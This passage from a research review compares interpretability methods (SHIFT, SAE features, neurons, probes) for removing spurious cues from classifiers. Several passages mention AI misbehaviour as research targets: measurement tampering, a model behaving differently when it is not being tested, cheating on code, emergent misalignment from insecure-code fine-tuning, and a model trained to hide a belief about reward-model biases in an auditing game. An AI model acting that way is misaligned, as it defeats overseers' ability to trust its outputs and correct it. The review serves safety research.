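Word deletion also relies on outside knowledge. Whoever writes the list already knows that "she" does not mean "nurse", because they have often seen each word without the other. So the objection doesn't favour either method, but it suggests that both may struggle with a cue that has never appeared apart from the intended signal, either in people's experience or in text.

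Another researcher doubted that the problem would arise in practice, because anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put that effort into creating better data instead. That is plainly right for these biographies. A person who can list the gendered words can swap them as easily as delete them, which turns a male professor's biography into a female professor's and leaves the label correct. The rules of the comparison exclude such examples, although making them takes the same knowledge as deleting the words.

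Marks answers that in some settings the obstacle is structural. For example, if a model tells people what they already believe, more examples that people can check will not expose it. This case is a better reason to want something like SHIFT than the biographies are.

Marks doubts, however, that SHIFT can work in this case yet. He expects the search for influential features to go mostly fine, but he expects the step of judging them to fail completely. If the features for "true" and "true according to smart humans" are active on the same passages, the original problem returns, with two features to tell apart instead of two models. Word deletion would probably fail too, because no list of words would help.

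Marks suggests that researchers could interpret a feature by its role in the model, meaning which other features affect it and which it affects. They could also look for problems where a bad model has to use features that a good one doesn't need. His example is *measurement tampering*, in which a model makes the sensors show success without achieving it. A classifier meant to judge whether a vault is secure might really judge what the vault's cameras will show. Its answer should then always depend on features related to cameras, which a person could easily recognise. A reader proposed that, in the truth case, a similar warning sign would be a feature for how smart the questioner is affecting which answer the model chose, and not just its phrasing.

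### Could neurons replace the features?

Even if a harder task required looking inside the model, SAEs might not be necessary. Marks and colleagues gave up on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them, but several studies in 2026 found neurons much easier to interpret.

Cammarata made the boldest claim in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire. Each neuron has two *poles*, one for positive activation and one for negative. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and for improved versions of InceptionV1, an old image classifier.

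Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

More systematic work supports the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be traced through neurons about as sparsely as through SAE features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

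Part of the change comes from looking at what a neuron does to the model's output, as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on text about the Gospel of John and on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

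These results do not directly contradict "Sparse Feature Circuits", because the studies use the word "neuron" differently. Each layer of a language model contains a block, known as an MLP, that expands the activations into a longer list of numbers, transforms them and compresses the result. The 2026 studies examined the numbers in the longer list. Marks and colleagues examined the numbers in the activations that their SAEs rewrote, such as the MLP's compressed output. Each number in that output is a sum of contributions from every number in the longer list, so there is less reason to expect it to mean anything by itself.

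The models also differ in size, and it is unclear whether findings from models hundreds of times larger than Pythia-70M apply to it. Size also affects how many units a person would have to inspect. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. SHIFT requires a person to inspect only the units that matter for one task, so the number to inspect might grow more slowly than the number needed per token.

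Nobody appears to have rerun SHIFT with MLP neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the closest practical tests, which used selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison with keywords is encouraging because a list of words matched SHIFT on the biographies.

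Detecting harmful text is still a different problem from removing a cue. Marks and colleagues found that the neurons most involved in detecting gender were also useful for detecting profession, and even an easily interpreted neuron can have this fault. The neurons Cammarata describes have a main job but often have smaller, related ones too, and "nurse" and "woman" are related in a great deal of text. A neuron for nursing that is also slightly active on "she" would count as clean in an audit, but ablating it would remove part of the signal that a profession classifier needs.

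## How have similar methods done on other tasks?

Classifiers built from SAE features have usually performed worse than ordinary probes trained on the same labels. Methods closer to SHIFT have had some successes, but on only a few tasks, and simple alternatives have matched several of those successes.

### SHIFT as a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues turned SHIFT into a test for comparing SAEs in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). They train a classifier on biased data, ablate features from each SAE separately, and see which SAE gives the best classifier.

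Nobody can inspect features by hand for hundreds of SAEs, so the researchers tried two substitutes for the human judge. The first was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each feature was related to each concept, based on the five passages where the feature was most active and the five words it promoted most. The researchers compared its ratings with 60 of their own. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. That is only moderate, even though they had already adjusted the instructions after looking at the disagreements.

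The second substitute needs no judge. The researchers train another probe to predict gender and ablate the features that contribute most to it. The probe is applied directly to the SAE's output, so a feature's contribution is easy to calculate:

contribution = (v · w)(m₁ − m₀)

Here v is the feature's direction, w is the gender probe's list of weights, and m₁ and m₀ are the feature's average activations in biographies of women and of men. A feature that is equally active in both gets a score of zero.

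This method is much faster, but it uses gender labels, which the original experiment didn't allow. It corresponds to the feature skyline in "Sparse Feature Circuits". Karvonen and colleagues report that Claude judged most of the features chosen this way to be interpretable. The method is reasonable if the aim is only to compare SAEs. But the interesting part of SHIFT was that a person could remove the cue without labels that isolate it, and a good score with this method doesn't show that.

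The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves, with each A standing for accuracy on the balanced set:

score = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

Without retraining, the original SHIFT results would score about 0.86 on Pythia, (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), and about 0.30 on Gemma, (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7). With retraining, both scores would be almost exactly 1, but the benchmark has no retraining step. A low score can therefore mean that the cue is still there or, as with Gemma, that ablation caused some other problem that retraining the probe would fix.

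The benchmark also gives weak evidence that SHIFT can do more than delete words. The original experiment on Pythia used 16 SAEs, including one at the embedding. Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% profession accuracy with a single SAE of a newer type at layer 4, compared with 88% for their version of the original set-up. Word deletion had reached 86.5% at that layer. The comparison with word deletion is loose because different people trained the classifiers and Karvonen's team had gender labels available.

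On Gemma, the researchers' biased classifier for professors and nurses scored 86% on profession and only 64% on gender, so it had already mostly learned the intended signal. They therefore reversed the test, ablating profession features and measuring the improvement in gender accuracy, which rose to 83% with the best SAE. When they trained the probe on larger batches, its gender accuracy was below 55% without any ablation. Marks and colleagues had a Gemma classifier that relied heavily on gender, probably in part because they deliberately picked the layer whose probe generalised worst. How much a classifier relies on the unintended signal before SHIFT is applied evidently depends on rather arbitrary training details, though someone with only the ambiguous set would struggle to know which details to choose.

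### Are the scores a good guide to SAE quality?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) made this test one of eight measures of SAE quality, choosing features only with the gender-probe method. It used four pairs of professions, such as surgeons and psychologists, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books and CDs. In the Amazon data, the spurious cue is whether a review is positive or negative, which is more interesting than gender because people can praise or criticise a product without using any word from a short list. But the benchmark mainly compares SAEs with each other, so it does not show how well word deletion would do.

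Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven types and found that the standard measures, which are based on accurate reconstruction from few features, did not reliably predict performance on the other tests. *Matryoshka SAEs*, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, were slightly worse than the leading types at reconstruction but best at removing spurious cues. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction but made most types of SAE worse at removing cues. The researchers suspect that larger SAEs split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so ablating a few of them leaves much of the concept in place.

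These findings supported testing SAEs on downstream tasks, since the usual measures had missed a real difference between them. But Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage at removing cues on the smaller model Pythia-160M, and later work cast doubt on the cue-removal score itself.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the benchmark on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Because the true features were known, unlike those of real language models, Chanin could measure how closely each SAE had recovered them. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and constructed a perfect one from 4,096 of the true features. When the test ablated 10 features, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

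The correlation between the cue-removal score and an SAE's true quality was +0.65 with 10 features ablated but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 features, the correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial model, though some of that variation may be noise. On the real Gemma model, the scores of two of four SAEs fell as training continued. Chanin, who had also worked on the benchmark, recommends that researchers stop using this score and a related one that measures whether ablating the features for one class leaves other classes alone.

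An SAE with less accurate features can beat a perfect one at removing a cue, which is a problem for the argument that success on a task shows a finding to be real. The less accurate SAE may do so partly because the score also depends on side effects that retraining would correct. This problem affects the original experiment less, since Marks and colleagues were testing whether SHIFT produced a good classifier, and it did. Ranking SAEs by small differences in the same kind of accuracy is a much more demanding use of the test.

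### Probes built from SAE features

Most of the negative evidence comes from a different use of SAEs, in which researchers trained a new probe on a small number of SAE features instead of ablating features from an existing classifier. They hoped this probe would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data than an ordinary probe, which uses all the activations.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried this on 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the results with those of five standard methods, including logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe. They also made the tasks harder by training the probes on as few as two examples, making one class much rarer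 than the other, mislabeling up to half the training examples, or testing on a different kind of text from the training examples.

For most of the comparisons, the researchers imagined someone who tries every available method and keeps whichever does best on held-out data, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve this person's results. Under normal conditions, the person would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and do slightly worse on average than without SAE probes. SAEs also gave no advantage when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. With wrong labels or changed text, held-out data would not reliably show which method was best, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

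SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when all the probes used only the last token of each text. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried this too, and the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a good way to use every token, and the rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues say that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team tried hard to find a strong baseline.

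One of their smaller experiments was closer to SHIFT. For three tasks on which SAE probes did badly when the text changed, they asked an AI model to rank each task's eight features by relevance. Dropping the features ranked least relevant improved results slightly on two tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The third task, identifying politicians, seemed to need all eight features.

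Features that looked relevant but failed on new data were a bigger problem than spurious features. For example, one task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the test used text translated into French. The most relevant feature scored 0.99 on the English text but only 0.64 after translation, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A person reading its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have no reason to reject it. SHIFT has the same weakness, since someone who keeps a feature because it looks relevant cannot be sure that it will work on new data.

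In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE probes on a task with more obvious practical value, detecting whether a user's request is harmful. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful, such as those that only asked the model to put a dangerous request into capital letters.

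Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt that were not in their training data. A probe using one SAE feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features did well on prompts similar to its training data but distinctly worse on the new kinds. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. This probe, too, did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent. SHIFT is less vulnerable to such loss because it keeps the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

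### Were these the right tasks?

Marks objected that interpretability had no obvious advantage on Google DeepMind's task. He considers a test of interpretability fair when people use their understanding to choose which features a classifier may use. By that standard, the small experiment in which an AI model ranked features is more relevant than the other 113-dataset comparisons, but three tasks with eight features each provide little evidence.

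Nanda, a co-author of both negative studies, replied that he would have accepted SAE probes doing slightly worse than ordinary ones, but that a large gap suggested SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He added that he had changed his mind about SAEs not only because of this experiment but also because other attempts had failed, SAEs had several known flaws, and the few successes seemed contrived.

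Marks is right that even perfect features need not give better probes, but his objection does not apply to the probe trained on the whole reconstruction. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so a probe on its reconstruction would do as well as one on the original activations. Google DeepMind's result is therefore evidence of a fault in the SAEs, even if we can infer little about SHIFT from it.

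*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) offers another explanation for the mixed record. It argues that SAEs are poor at acting on concepts people have already specified, such as harmful intent, but good at suggesting concepts nobody has thought of. In one of its examples, a search for what makes people click on news headlines, SAE features led to better hypotheses than topic modelling or asking a language model. Another example is a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended with that word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

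A flawed feature does less harm in this kind of work, because researchers can check a hypothesis about headlines against the data before relying on it. But Peng and colleagues base their case on two main successes, and one of them, the headline study, was their own. Simple methods can also compete with SAEs at discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have reached the same conclusion with the probe. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to find similar formatting differences in their own data, and think they could plausibly have found them without SAEs given more time.

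The biography experiment tested only whether people could act on a cue they already knew about. Peng and colleagues would expect SAEs to have little advantage on such a task. Marks values this kind of work more than they do, as long as nobody has data that would isolate the cue.

That condition reflects his rule of choosing tasks with a structural obstacle to ordinary training, such as data that are very hard to get or behaviour that people cannot judge. Detecting a model that cheats on a programming task too subtly for reviewers to notice would qualify, as would detecting one that misbehaves only when it can rule out being tested. Detecting harmful requests does not qualify when thousands of labelled examples are available.

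Marks set out the rule in full only after these negative results, so it may be a way of explaining them away. However, SHIFT already followed the same idea in 2024, and the rule would be shown wrong if interpretability methods kept losing on tasks that do have such an obstacle.

### Tasks with a structural obstacle

There are few results on such tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues mention an earlier study on stopping a model from writing regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. When labelled examples were scarce, ablating SAE features worked better than competing methods. Smith and colleagues consider that setting somewhat contrived, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that SAEs can probably capture easily.

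In 2025, Helena Casademunt, Marks and others adapted SHIFT's approach for fine-tuning. Their method ablates unwanted concepts while the model is learning, rather than afterwards, so that the model is less likely to rely on them. They first used it on multiple-choice questions with a spurious cue, a task Marks describes as only slightly richer than the biography task.

They then tried a much harder problem. Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can also make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, and they wanted to prevent that side effect. With ablation, the model still learned to write insecure code but was up to ten times less misaligned than one fine-tuned in the usual way.

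This is probably the best evidence so far that SHIFT's basic idea can work where word deletion would not, since there is no obvious list of words to delete from the code. But tenfold is the best case, and the comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The task is also to control what the model learns without changing its training data. If the data could be changed, people could probably train the bad behaviour away with examples of good behaviour, by Marks's reasoning, because they can easily notice it in conversation. As with the biographies, the comparison is fair, but the problem may have an easier solution in practice.

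Marks and others also ran an *auditing game* in 2025, in which investigators tried to work out what was wrong with a model. The model had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Its developers had trained it to believe that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are biased in favour of these habits. They had also trained it never to disclose this belief. Interpretability methods could show that the model represented the idea of reward-model biases when it displayed the habits, which suggested that the habits had a common cause.

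Some methods that used only the model's behaviour also worked well in the game, as did searching the model's training data by meaning. They worked even though the game seems well suited to interpretability, because the model would not answer a direct question honestly. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than he had realised. He counts this almost entirely as evidence against the need for interpretability in general, rather than against SAEs.

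In Nanda's example of a successful intervention, the simpler method also worked better, although this one used the model's internals. Anthropic wanted to study a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when it was being tested, and found that simple steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, worked better than more complex methods. That result is stronger evidence against elaborate tools such as SAEs than against looking inside the model.
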